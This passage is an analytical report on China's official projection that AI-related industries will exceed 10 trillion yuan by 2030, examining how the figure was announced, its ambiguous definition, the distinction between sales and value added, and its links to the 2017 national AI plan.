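# China's target of 10 trillion yuan for AI-related industries by 2030

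## Establishing what was announced

On 6 March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), told a press conference in Beijing that the country's industries related to artificial intelligence (AI) would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic and social programme for 2026 to 2030. That was about 1.45 trillion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time, about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. Zheng's figure is a target only in a loose sense, and it has a weaker standing than the formal targets in Chinese planning.

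### The congress, the plan and the two ministries

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, holds its annual meeting at the same time as an advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. Together the meetings are known as the "Two Sessions", where the government sets out its economic intentions (DW, 2026). Zheng spoke at one of the press conferences that ministers hold on the sidelines.

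A five-year plan starts with recommendations from the Communist Party's Central Committee, which adopted those for the 15th plan in October 2025. The NDRC and other departments then turned these into a draft outline, which included a table of numerical indicators. The NPC approved the outline on 12 March 2026 and passed a National Development Planning Law the same day, as China Information News (2026) reported. Zheng spoke six days before the vote, when the plan was still formally a draft. That mattered little, since the congress has never rejected a five-year plan.

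The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the planning ministry of the State Council, China's executive branch. It drafts the five-year plans and reports to the National People's Congress every March on the State Council's behalf. Its *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026) covers the past year's results and the draft plan for the coming one. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*, reported that the NDRC had also set up more than 30 national bases for trying out AI applications and was pressing state-owned firms to open over 1,000 settings where suppliers could use AI.

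The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issues technical standards for AI devices, brings AI suppliers together with manufacturers, and publishes the most familiar measure of the industry's size. The day before Zheng spoke, MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, put this measure, the "core" AI industry, at more than 1.2 trillion yuan and the number of AI companies at over 6,200, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Chen's *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架* (2026) reports that Wei Wei, who runs MIIT's science and technology department, repeated the 1.2 trillion figure in October and described it as an estimate.

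One ministry announced the 10 trillion yuan target, and a different one publishes the figure most people would use to check it. The two officials also used different terms. Li spoke of the core industry, while Zheng spoke of "AI-related industries". Zheng's term sounds broader and probably is, although in July an NDRC official used it for an industry of just over one trillion yuan in 2025.

### Zheng's words

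Zheng shared the platform with the finance and commerce ministers, the governor of the central bank and the chairman of the securities regulator. They took 17 questions in two and a half hours, according to PR Newswire (2026). Zheng gave the AI figure while defending the government's goal of 4.5 to 5 per cent economic growth in 2026. He said the goal rested on solid foundations and named four efforts that would help to achieve it: better macroeconomic policy, a stronger domestic market, a modern industrial system, and the removal of blockages in the economy. AI came under the modern industrial system.

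GMT8 Press' *Zheng Zhaejie* (2026) has the longest English version of that part of the answer, apparently a machine translation (the title misspells Zheng's name). Zheng divided industrial policy into two parts. The first was upgrading existing industry, for which he cited 200 billion yuan of long-term special government bonds to pay for new equipment. The second was cultivating "new pillars". He began with Beidou, China's satellite navigation system, and said the government would promote the growth of the Beidou industry to more than 1 trillion yuan within five years. He next promised to deepen AI Plus, the state programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services, and there he gave the 10 trillion yuan figure. He then discussed venture capital and a new national fund for mergers and acquisitions, which he expected to draw in over 1 trillion yuan.

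The AI figure was one of several round numbers in a speech meant to inspire confidence, and in that passage the speaker did not define it or say how large the same industries were in 2025. The speaker gave the figure directly after AI Plus, as the result that the programme should bring. The short English dispatch that most foreign readers saw, Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026), puts the number first and AI Plus in a separate sentence after it, so the connection is easy to miss.

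The versions word the forecast differently. In GMT8 Press's long text, the scale of AI-related industries "is expected to exceed" 10 trillion yuan. The outlet's digest and *China's AI-related industries will grow to over 10 trillion yuan* (2026), from the state broadcaster's English channel, CGTN, both use "will grow to over". Xinhua uses "will be valued at more than", which could mislead readers, who may take it to mean the stock-market value of companies. The Chinese term behind "scale" usually means total sales or output.

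The firmest wording is in Chinese, but it comes from a summary by Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service. The summary applies one verb, *tuidong* ("to push forward"), to three figures: 100 trillion yuan for services, 1 trillion for Beidou and 10 trillion for AI. Read that way, the government undertakes to bring about all three. GMT8's long version uses "promote" for Beidou and "is expected" for AI, but its digest swaps them, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single verb in translation.

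Zheng does not use the word "target" in any of the versions. In nearly all of them, he says what will happen, or what he expects to happen, if policy goes as planned. "Official projection" would be the most exact term for the figure. "Target" is acceptable shorthand as long as readers don't assume the figure comes with the mechanisms that accompany actual targets.

Two errors appear in coverage of the statement. CGTN converted 10 trillion yuan to "around $1.4 billion", but the correct figure is around $1.4 trillion. Both GMT8 texts give the deadline as the end of the 14th Five-Year Plan, which ended in 2025, before Zheng made the forecast. Finet's Chinese text and Xinhua's English text both give it as the end of the 15th.

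### How much a figure of this kind binds anyone

Since the 11th plan, in 2006, China's five-year plan outlines have divided their indicators into two classes. Ministries and provinces must meet binding indicators (*yueshuxing*), and superiors judge officials by whether they do. Indicative ones (*yuqixing*, literally "expected") are what planners think the economy should achieve, mostly through the decisions of firms and households, while government maintains the conditions for this.

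The Beijing Municipal Government's recent plan for the capital's digital economy up to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, labels every row of its indicator table as binding or indicative. The indicative targets include raising the digital economy's share of the city's output from 46.4 per cent in 2025 to more than 50 per cent, and a fourfold increase in the number of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) that the city's computers produce per unit of electricity. A binding target is to lower the power usage effectiveness of existing data centres, meaning the electricity a centre draws divided by what reaches the computing equipment, from 1.40 to below 1.35. The difference makes sense because a city can refuse permits to wasteful data centres or make them refit, but it cannot order companies to find customers.

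By the same logic, a figure for the output of AI-related industries would be indicative even if it had a row in the national table. Zheng's figure has less formal standing than that, because he did not present it as one of the outline's indicators and the reports of his remarks do not trace it to the outline. A number in the table has a base year, a unit and a label, and the congress votes on the document that contains it. Zheng gave his figure in answer to a journalist, and such answers are not put to a vote. If the output of AI-related industries reaches only 7 trillion yuan in 2030, no province will have failed an assessment because of it, and people may not even agree that the figure was missed.

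The outline uses a different measure. It aims to raise the core industries of the digital economy, which include much more than AI, to 12.5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030. China's GDP passed 140 trillion yuan in 2025, and 12.5 per cent of an economy that size would be 17.5 trillion. Zheng's 10 trillion yuan does not imply that AI will make up more than half of the digital core, because his figure is a "scale", while the GDP share counts value added, which is output minus the goods and services bought in to make it. China could therefore meet either target without meeting the other.

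In the *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, the Chinese text of the outline, the digital chapters form a separate part on building a "digital China". Chapter 12 covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, chapter 13 covers the use of digital and intelligent technology across the economy, and chapter 14 covers keeping the sector's development healthy and orderly. Zheng's projection would come true only if these efforts went well, so the plan supports the figure but does not commit to it.

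The figure still matters. Zheng runs the ministry that drafted the plan, he gave the number while the draft was before the congress, and state media put it in their headlines that afternoon. Lower officials in China are used to treating such remarks as a sign of where money and approval will go, so a projection from him can shape behaviour even without legal force. However, it has no built-in test that could show it to be wrong.

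### The other 10 trillion yuan

At the same press conference, Zheng gave a second figure of more than 10 trillion yuan for 2030, which is easily confused with the first. It covers six "emerging pillar industries": integrated circuits, aerospace, biomedicine, the low-altitude economy (drones and other aircraft that fly near the ground), new kinds of energy storage, and intelligent robots. AI as such is not on the list, but Zheng had introduced it under the similar heading of "new pillars". According to China Daily's *每日一词* (2026), "emerging pillar industry" is an official term for industries that are both young and already important to the whole economy, and it first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2026. The plan outline also covers the two subjects separately, with emerging industries in chapter 5, in the part on the industrial system, far from the digital chapters.

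Zheng gave more detail about this figure. CCTV+'s *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10 trln yuan in 2030* (2026) quotes Zheng as saying that the output of the six industries "approached six trillion yuan in 2025" and should "double or more, expanding to over 10 trillion yuan" by 2030. The arithmetic is slightly loose, because doubling just under 6 trillion gives nearly 12 trillion, while 10 trillion is only about 1.7 times the 2025 figure. Reaching 10 trillion would take growth of about 11 per cent a year, and doubling would take nearly 15 per cent. Readers can still calculate the implied growth from the starting point, end point and list of six industries, but they can't do this for the AI figure until someone settles what it includes.

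At a briefing on 3 November 2026, Ren Zhongbao, a deputy department head at the NDRC, again said that the six pillar industries should double to more than 10 trillion yuan. He cited as early evidence China's production of 442.8 billion integrated circuits in the first nine months of the year, 23.3 per cent more than a year before. His colleague Wang Ruomeng spoke about AI Plus and its next trials, in mining, work at height and disaster relief. *十五五”末新兴支柱产业产值有望超10万亿元* (2026), Beijing Business Today's report on the briefing, has the pillar figure in its headline but does not mention the 10 trillion yuan for AI. One newspaper report is weak evidence, and the NDRC may well have repeated the AI figure elsewhere, but the omission fits the impression that the ministry treats the pillar figure as the more settled of the two.

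Adding the two totals could count the same sales twice. Chips and intelligent robots are on the pillar list, and a broad definition of AI-related industries would include much of both.

Zheng has also given two other estimates of about 10 trillion yuan that could be confused with the AI target. According to GMT8 Press' *Zheng Zhajie* (2026), he estimated at the same event that traditional industries would add more than 10 trillion yuan to the market over five years as they modernise. That figure is an increase, whereas the AI and pillar figures are levels. In October 2025, when the party published its recommendations for the plan, he had spoken of around 10 trillion yuan of new "market space" over the next five years, according to Ren and Zhang's *Govt expects over $1t of market space addition in five years* (2025). This is probably an earlier form of the estimate for traditional industries,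 not the first announcement of the AI target, which came more than four months later.

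## Deciding what counts as an AI-related industry

The NDRC does not seem to have published a definition of the "AI-related industries" in Zheng's 10 trillion yuan figure, and none appears in reports of the press conference or in later remarks by its officials.

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, came closest to clarifying the term on 7 July 2026. According to *中国のAI関連産業、今年の成長率は30％超の見通し* (2026), in People's Daily Online's Japanese edition, Wang told reporters that China's AI-related industry had passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and would probably grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026. The 2025 figure is close to MIIT's figure for the core industry and far below any broader count, so Wang was probably describing the core industry. Neither official has said whether Zheng meant the same thing in March. If he did, the industry has to grow at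 least eightfold in five years to meet the target, but if he meant something broader, Wang's figure is the wrong starting point.

### Four overlapping labels

The best documented label is the "core AI industry". MIIT officials quote a figure for its size that comes from an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute attached to the ministry. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) gives the total as the institute's own calculation and describes an industry with three layers: infrastructure, which is mainly computing power and data; models and frameworks, the latter being the software tools developers use to build models; and applications, which are the products and services that use them.

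CAICT counts more in the "core" AI industry than the word suggests. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives the institute's 2024 revenue figures as 309.9 billion yuan for infrastructure, 31.5 billion for models and frameworks, and 566.5 billion for applications. Smartphones, computers and connected vehicles with AI features drove the growth in applications, so the core includes some consumer hardware. Developers of large language models, which many foreign readers would think of as China's AI industry, fall under models and frameworks, which brought in about 3.5 per cent of the 2024 total. That category's share was 7 per cent in 2025, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026).

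A second label, "core industries of the smart economy" (or "intelligent economy"), comes from the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the policy document that launched AI Plus. The document calls for these industries to be growing rapidly by 2027 but does not list them. In April 2026 another MIIT institute, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), estimated their 2025 revenue at 4.77 trillion yuan, about four times the core figure, and forecast 12.6 trillion for 2030 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*).

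Ma describes AI-related industries as those "powered by artificial intelligence" and names no sectors. In its document, the State Council calls for vigorous development of connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, intelligent robots, smart home devices and wearables, so these products might belong. One guess is that CCID counts such goods at their full price, along with more of the chip and software trades, which could plausibly produce a total four times the core.

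This boundary fits Zheng's forecast best of those available. He gave his number directly after mentioning AI Plus, and CCID's forecast of 12.6 trillion yuan is compatible with his "more than 10 trillion". But CCID presented its forecast four weeks after he spoke, and the NDRC has not publicly connected the two forecasts. Local governments have still begun to use the label. Chongqing's municipal plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), sets a 2030 goal of 250 billion yuan for smart-economy core industries.

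English coverage adds to the confusion. Ma's article, published on China Daily's website, calls CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan the revenue of the "AI core sector". Four months later, China Daily put the "artificial intelligence industry" at 1.2 trillion yuan for the same year. The similar labels could lead readers to think the two figures measure the same thing, though the first is about four times the second.

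The third label, "AI-related sectors", appears in output statistics. China Daily reports that the industrial output of these sectors grew by more than 30 per cent in the first half of 2026, and gives integrated circuits and intelligent equipment for vehicles as examples. Both are whole branches of manufacturing, so a plant that makes simple control chips for washing machines would count alongside one that makes AI accelerators. Cloud services and software would not count, since they aren't manufacturing.

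This 30 per cent is probably not comparable with Wang's forecast of more than 30 per cent for the "AI-related industry". Chinese figures for growth in industrial output normally measure value added, adjusted for inflation, whereas Wang spoke of market size. China Daily also gives no amount in yuan for the sectors, so the growth rate cannot be converted into a total to compare with the 10 trillion yuan target.

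The target uses the label "AI-related industries". In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council used that label for a wider group of industries around the core, with a separate and much larger figure. In July, Wang used it for something the size of the core, which departs from the older meaning.

Cities may also define the AI industry in their own ways. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry above 550 billion yuan, which would be nearly half of the national core. CAICT finds that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong together account for more than 80 per cent of the national total. It seems more likely that Shanghai counts firms or products that CAICT leaves out than that it earned more than half of the share of a group that includes Beijing and Guangdong.

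### What official statistics can and cannot settle

The National Bureau of Statistics, which calculates China's GDP, does not appear to have published a classification of the AI industry. Its nearest equivalent is *数字经济及其核心产业统计分类（2021）*, which regroups categories from the standard list of Chinese industries to classify the digital economy. *数字经济核心产业分类与国际专利分类参照关系表（2023）*, a guide for matching patents to these industries, quotes the definition of core digital industries as those that supply the technology, products, services and infrastructure for digitalisation, or depend entirely on digital technology and data. They fall into four groups: businesses that make digital products, those that service and sell them, those that apply digital technology, and those driven by data and other digital inputs.

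AI cuts across these groups instead of having its own. Chip factories belong to the first group, software firms to the third and many online platforms to the fourth. The bureau therefore describes AI's economic effect using figures for related industries. Qianlong's *国家统计局：“人工智能+”行动持续释放经济新动能* (2026) reports an October briefing at which the bureau said that digital product manufacturing had contributed more than a third of industrial growth in the first three quarters. Value added in information transmission, software and IT services rose by 10.4 per cent, and the bureau named AI as an important reason but gave no total for AI itself.

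*人工智能统计与核算问题研究* (Peng, Peng and Chen, 2022) found no unified standard for AI accounting in China or abroad, and warned that the statistics had fallen behind the industry. It attributed part of the difficulty to the technology itself, because AI is always embedded in some other product and its scope keeps expanding. It proposed a classification with three levels: AI foundations, AI products and AI applications.

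A more recent attempt shows how many arbitrary choices a usable count requires. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) separates a core industry from an "application industry", meaning the use of AI in the rest of the economy. It proposes measuring only the core for now and adding the application industry "when conditions mature". Geng works at the statistics bureau's research institute, so the proposal is close to official thinking, though it is not official policy. The abstract of a companion conference paper, *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), describes the work as provincial pilot calculations.

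Zhu and colleagues divide the core into computing power services, data services, algorithm models and intelligent terminals (devices such as robots and drones). They count every firm in industries that belong entirely to the core. For firms in other industries, the statisticians search descriptions of each firm's main business for any of 110 keywords, and government departments then confirm or reject the firms that match. The keywords include "deep learning" and "AI chips", but also "computer", "database" and "blockchain".

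The paper's catalogue of whole industries for Zhejiang province is broader still. It includes chip design and manufacturing, computer assembly, industrial robots, 3D-printing equipment and smart equipment for vehicles. It also includes internet access, search engines, digital content for games and animation, financial information services, and online platforms for shopping and ride-hailing. Few people would call all of these AI. An online marketplace relies on recommendation algorithms, for example, but its revenue comes mostly from merchants who want to reach customers.

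But the catalogue has no entry for mobile phone manufacturing. Zhejiang would count a phone maker only if the keyword search found it and the departments approved it, whereas AI phones are among the products that drive CAICT's application layer. Both counts are called "core AI industry", but one could grow while the other did not. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to an unnamed "Region A" and found that revenue grew by 11.6 per cent in 2024, while CAICT put national growth at 24 per cent that year. The region may have done worse than the country, but a list with many mature internet and computer businesses would also lower the growth rate.

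CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and the other setting out how to identify an AI company. According to China Daily, they are meant to provide a common basis for statistics, policymaking and business practice. The standard for identifying companies is at least as important as the one defining the sector. Alibaba, for example, develops the Qwen models and sells cloud computing, but it also runs some of China's largest shopping sites. Counting all its revenue as AI revenue would produce a very different total from counting only its AI products. The published figure of more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026 does not show how CAICT handles such cases.

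Even finished standards would not settle what Zheng meant by AI-related industries. Industry standards in China are recommendations, and these come from an institute under MIIT, so the NDRC could keep its own definition. MIIT still reports the size of the core AI industry. Yao Jia, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, did so again on 24 November, according to China.org.cn's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026).

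### Sales are not value added

Even if everyone agreed on which firms to include, the 10 trillion yuan target would be easy to misread, because an industry's "scale" (*chanye guimo*) measures sales, whereas GDP measures value added. If a company sells a robot for 90,000 yuan after spending 60,000 on parts and other supplies, the sale adds 90,000 to the industry's scale and 30,000 to GDP.

Take that ratio of one-third as an assumption for all AI-related industries. Sales of 10 trillion yuan in 2030 would then contain about 3.3 trillion of value added. China's GDP was 140.19 trillion yuan in 2025, and growth of 5 per cent a year in nominal terms (that is, including inflation) would bring it to about 179 trillion in 2030:

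140.19 × 1.05⁵ ≈ 179

The industries would contribute 3.3 trillion yuan to a GDP of 179 trillion, or about 1.8 per cent. Dividing their sales by GDP would instead give 5.6 per cent, about three times as much.

The one-third ratio is uncertain because it depends on the mix of firms in the total, and Zheng gave no breakdown. Firms that assemble devices pass most of their revenue on to suppliers, while software firms keep much more of it. At a ratio of one-fifth, the 10 trillion yuan would be worth 1.1 per cent of GDP, and at one-half it would be worth 2.8 per cent.

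Value added can also be compared with the plan outline's goal for the core digital industries, which is 12.5 per cent of GDP, or about 22.4 trillion yuan in an economy of 179 trillion. If all the AI-related industries counted as core digital industries, their 3.3 trillion yuan of value added would be about 15 per cent of that total.

### One chip, four sales

Adding up sales also counts some money more than once. For example, a Chinese firm might make an AI chip and sell it for 100,000 yuan. A manufacturer builds the chip into a server and charges 130,000 for that part of the server. A cloud company buys it and, over the server's working life, rents out the computing power for 200,000 to a software developer, who uses it to run an AI application and collects 260,000 in subscriptions. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody buys anything from outside the chain.

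| Seller | Sales (yuan) | Paid to the previous seller | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip maker | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Server maker | 130,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Cloud company | 200,000 | 130,000 | 70,000 |
| Application developer | 260,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 690,000 | 430,000 | 260,000 |

The final users paid 260,000 yuan, but the four firms together report sales of 690,000 yuan. That total includes the price of the chip four times, once from the sale of the chip itself and three times because the later sellers pass the cost on to their customers.

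The chain's contribution to GDP would fall between the two, at 390,000 yuan, made up of 130,000 of investment in the server and 260,000 of spending on the application. National accountants treat the server as an investment, not a supply that the cloud company uses up, so they do not subtract its cost from the company's value added. The figure falls to 260,000 only after subtracting the wear on the server. Real firms also buy electricity, office space and foreign components from outside the chain, which lowers the share of value added further. If the chip were imported, its 100,000 yuan would still count towards the Chinese server maker's sales, although no one in China had earned it.

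The amount of double counting depends on which industries are included. Counting only chip makers would give 100,000 yuan in this example. Each further stage adds its full sales, including what it paid the previous stage. A wider definition therefore raises the total partly by including new activity and partly by counting some activity again.

Corporate structure has a similar effect. If one company designed the chip, built the server, ran the cloud and sold the application, its accounts would show only the 260,000 yuan from outside customers. Huawei covers much of this chain, from chips to cloud services. Mergers could shrink the industry's measured size, and spin-offs could enlarge it, even if companies produced the same things.

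It is unclear whether CAICT corrects for this. The three layers in TechNode's report add up to 907.9 billion yuan, which matches the headline figure of more than 900 billion, so the institute seems to make no deduction when it combines them, though it may remove some overlap within each layer first. To fix the problem, Peng and colleagues propose a satellite account, a separate set of tables linked to the national accounts. Its supply and use tables would show who produces AI goods and services and who buys them, so statisticians could separate sales to final users from sales to other producers.

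### Phones, computers and cars

The choice of boundary has its most visible effect on devices. Wang reported in July that China had shipped more than 100 million AI phones, AI computers and other smart devices in 2025. If the whole device counts as an AI product, 100 million devices at an assumed average price of 3,000 yuan bring in 300 billion yuan, or 3 per cent of the 10 trillion. But that price includes a screen, a battery, a camera and a case, which a phone without AI would also need. If only the parts specific to AI count, such as a more powerful processor and extra memory, and they are worth an assumed 300 yuan per device, the same shipments add only 30 billion yuan.

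The gap between the two rules widens as sales rise. *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (Wang, Sun and Du, 2026) reports that shipments of such devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026. If the second half matches the first, the full-year figure would be 600 billion yuan under one rule and 60 billion under the other.

Much of this growth may come from AI devices replacing ordinary ones. Wang Ruomeng expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, and the State Council wants the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 90 per cent by 2030. If a manufacturer sold a million ordinary phones in 2024 and a million AI phones in 2030 at the same price, its revenue would not have grown, but a rule that counts whole devices would move all of it into the AI industry. Most phone and computer sales could be reclassified this way by 2030,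 which would bring the target closer with little new spending by consumers.

Whether to count the whole product matters more for cars because each one costs so much. Ten million connected cars at an assumed 150,000 yuan each would come to 1.5 trillion yuan, more than the whole core AI industry in 2025. China sells well over twenty million cars a year, many with some form of driver assistance. CAICT therefore cannot be counting many complete vehicles, even though connected vehicles are among the products driving its application layer. It presumably counts the intelligent equipment inside them. If the NDRC's definition included whole cars, ten million of them would make up 15 per cent of the 10 trillion yuan target.

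On 8 May 2026, MIIT and two other government bodies issued GB/Z 177-2026, a national standard for grading how intelligent AI devices are (CGTN, *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading*, 2026). By October, specific standards covered seven kinds of product, including phones, computers, televisions and glasses. More than 100 products had reached the "assist" level, at which a device can understand what its user intends and offer help unprompted, according to Chen.

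A statistician could use these grades to decide which devices to count, but not how much of each device's price to include. The existing shipment figures are little help with either question. The 100 million devices for 2025 shipped before the standard existed, so officials must have used some other test, and the 2026 figure is not broken down by grade.

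## Checking the figure against the 2017 plan

Zheng's figure for 2030 matches one the State Council set almost nine years earlier. In July 2017, it issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's first national AI strategy. One of the plan's goals was for AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

The 2017 plan has three stages. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Each stage also has two goals in yuan, one for the core AI industry and one for related industries. The amounts below are the same in the plan's Chinese text and in the English version, *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). The last column is the goal for related industries divided by the goal for the core industry.

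| Deadline | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Related yuan per core yuan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion | 6.7 |
| 2025 | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion | 12.5 |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion | 10.0 |

China Daily repeated both 2030 goals in December 2017 and again in *National AI plan to drive development* (2019), a report from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

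### What the plan meant by related industries

The State Council did not define "related industries" in the plan, but it listed what it wanted to develop. Its list of emerging AI industries covers AI software and chips, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, virtual reality, smart devices such as phones, watches and glasses, and the sensors that connect everyday objects to the internet. Its list for industrial upgrading covers older sectors that should adopt AI: manufacturing, agriculture, logistics, finance, commerce and household goods. Later passages also call for adopting AI in schools, hospitals, courts, transport and environmental protection.

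The plan describes the core industry of 2030 as a complete chain of core technologies, key systems, supporting platforms and intelligent applications. That description seems to match the emerging industries, which would make the older sectors the related ones. This is the most natural reading, but the text does not link either list to either goal.

If it is right, the 10 trillion yuan must cover only part of the related sectors' output, presumably the part that results from AI. Manufacturing alone makes up about a quarter of China's GDP, or some 35 trillion yuan of value added in 2025, and its sales are higher still.

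The Chinese wording supports this. At each stage, the core industry is to reach a certain size and *daidong* ("pull along") larger related industries. English readers can easily miss the verb. Creemers and colleagues reverse it in the first stage, where the related industries seem to drive the core industry, and omit it from the other two. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) keeps the causal sense but inconsistently describes the 1 trillion yuan for 2020 as an "expansion" of related industries and the 10 trillion for 2030 as their yearly contribution to the economy. Shao (2026), in *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望*, a set of Japanese slides on China's AI industry, treats the amounts as sales.

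The choice greatly affects the total. Suppose a factory pays a core AI firm 2 million yuan for a system that inspects car parts and spends another 3 million on cameras and conveyors to go with it. The factory sells 100 million yuan of parts a year, including 5 million in new business won through better quality. A statistician could record 3 million, 5 million or 100 million yuan of related output, and the plan gives no basis for choosing among them.

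### How the goals turned out

The core industry has beaten every goal, on CAICT's figures. For 2020 this takes some working out. Shao's chart of the institute's series shows growth of 33.3 per cent in 2025, from about 900 billion yuan the year before, and Shao calls this the fastest growth after 2023's. The chart's scale for growth stops at 45 per cent. If the industry grew by at most 45 per cent in 2023 and at most 33.3 per cent in each of 2021, 2022 and 2024, its size in 2020 was at least:

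900 ÷ (1.333³ × 1.45) ≈ 262 billion yuan

That is well above the goal of 150 billion. The 900 billion for 2024 was already more than double the goal for 2025.

China's core AI industry passed its 2030 goal in 2025. CCID's AI research group (2026), in *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁*, still cited an MIIT figure of more than 900 billion yuan "as of September 2025", but this was probably the total for 2024, the latest full year at the time. MIIT then put the industry's size in 2025 at over 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), and soon afterwards raised the figure to over 1.2 trillion.

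The early finish depends on what CAICT counts as core. Applications made up 55 per cent of its 2025 total, according to *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40%* (2026). Some of these, such as AI systems for factories or hospitals, could just as well count as related business. Without applications, the core would have been about 540 billion yuan, which is above the 2025 goal but only about half of the 2030 one. The plan's description of the core includes intelligent applications, so CAICT has a good case for counting them.

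Provincial figures suggest that the national count could also be much higher. Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026) puts Zhejiang's core AI revenue at 713.1 billion yuan in 2025. Adding Shanghai's figure of more than 550 billion gives a total of over 1.26 trillion, which would leave almost nothing of CAICT's national figure for Beijing, Guangdong and everywhere else. If every province counted as generously as Zhejiang, the core would have passed 1 trillion yuan before 2025.

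There seems to be no official national count for related industries for either 2020 or 2025. The State Council's plan calls for annual and mid-term evaluations, allows changes based on whether each stage's goals have been met, and places an office in the science ministry to promote the work. But no published evaluation appears to contain a total for related industries, and neither MIIT nor the NDRC, the two ministries that now speak most about the size of AI, has supplied one.

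Some local governments did count. Xuhui district's *徐汇区人工智能产业高质量发展“十四五”规划* puts "AI and related industries" in that part of Shanghai at 45.3 billion yuan in 2020. This figure doesn't separate AI from related industries, and one district's total can't tell us the size of the industry nationally.

Wang Ruomeng's 1 trillion yuan, one of two national figures for 2025 that might seem to fill the gap, appears to cover only the core AI industry. The Chinese phrase that Jwview, a Chinese financial news site, quotes Wang as using, *rengong zhineng xiangguan chanye*, does literally mean "AI-related industries". But in the 2017 plan's sense of that term, 1 trillion would be only a fifth of the goal for 2025. Wang presented it as good news, which is another sign that the figure was for the core.

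The other figure is CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan for the core industries of the smart economy, only about 5 per cent below the 5 trillion goal. According to Ma, the total had grown from 2.0 trillion at 54.1 per cent a year, which implies a starting date of 2023. But CCID's total probably includes the core AI industry, which the 2017 plan counts separately. Subtracting CAICT's 1.2 trillion for that industry leaves about 3.6 trillion yuan, or 71 per cent of the goal. This comparison also assumes that the remainder covers the industries the State Council meant in 2017, which CCID has not claimed.

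So nobody can say whether China met the 5 trillion yuan goal. It may have met it easily if "related industries" includes most of the business of firms that use AI, or missed it by a wide margin if the term includes only the extra business that AI created.

### Ten yuan for every one

The 2030 goals imply ten yuan of related output for each yuan of core output. The evidence suggests that this ratio is not a measured relationship, so multiplying CAICT's figure by ten is probably not a reliable way to estimate the related industries.

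Economists would normally measure such a ratio with an input–output table, which records what each industry buys from every other, and use it to trace how a yuan of AI sales leads to production elsewhere. This needs a separate entry for AI, which China's statisticians did not have in 2017. The plan also does not give the size of the core industry at the time, so Caixin Global had to use an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, from the market research firm iiMedia Research. From there the core would have had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the plan's first goal, and then by only about 20 per cent a year to meet the next two. The size of the first increase suggests that the planners included much more in the core industry than iiMedia did.

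The goals also fit poorly with a measured ratio between the related and core industries. Between 2020 and 2025, the core goal rises by 250 billion yuan and the related goal by 4 trillion, or 16 times as much. Over the next five years, they rise by 600 billion and 5 trillion, a ratio of about 8 to 1. The related goal grows by 38 per cent a year in the first period and 15 per cent in the second, while the core goal grows at a nearly constant rate. The planners may have chosen 1, 5 and 10 trillion yuan for the related goal because they are round numbers. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they expected factories and banks to adopt AI in a rush after 2020 and then slow down.

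Officials showed little interest in where the amounts came from. The day after the plan's release, Wang Zhigang, then a vice-minister of science, went through its three stages in an interview with Xinhua without mentioning either series of yuan figures. That December, Lu Chuncong, a director at CAICT, told China Daily that the plan was more concerned with technological breakthroughs than MIIT's new action plan for 2018 to 2020, which dealt more with industry. Triolo and Kania point out in *Translation*, their English version of the action plan, that MIIT's plan contains concrete measures of progress. The planners may have had unpublished calculations, but from what is public, the ratio looks like an assumption.

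The ten-to-one ratio also gives an odd result for 2025. Ten times a core of 1.2 trillion yuan is 12 trillion, so the related industries would already have passed their 2030 goal, and Zheng would have been forecasting growth to less than the current level. The plan's ratio for 2020 gives 8 trillion, and its ratio for 2025 gives 15 trillion. CCID's figure, after the same subtraction as before, gives about three yuan in related industries for each yuan in the core. If that ratio held until 2030, related industries of 10 trillion yuan would need a core of 3.3 trillion, more than three times the target the State Council set in 2017.

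### An old goal or a new estimate

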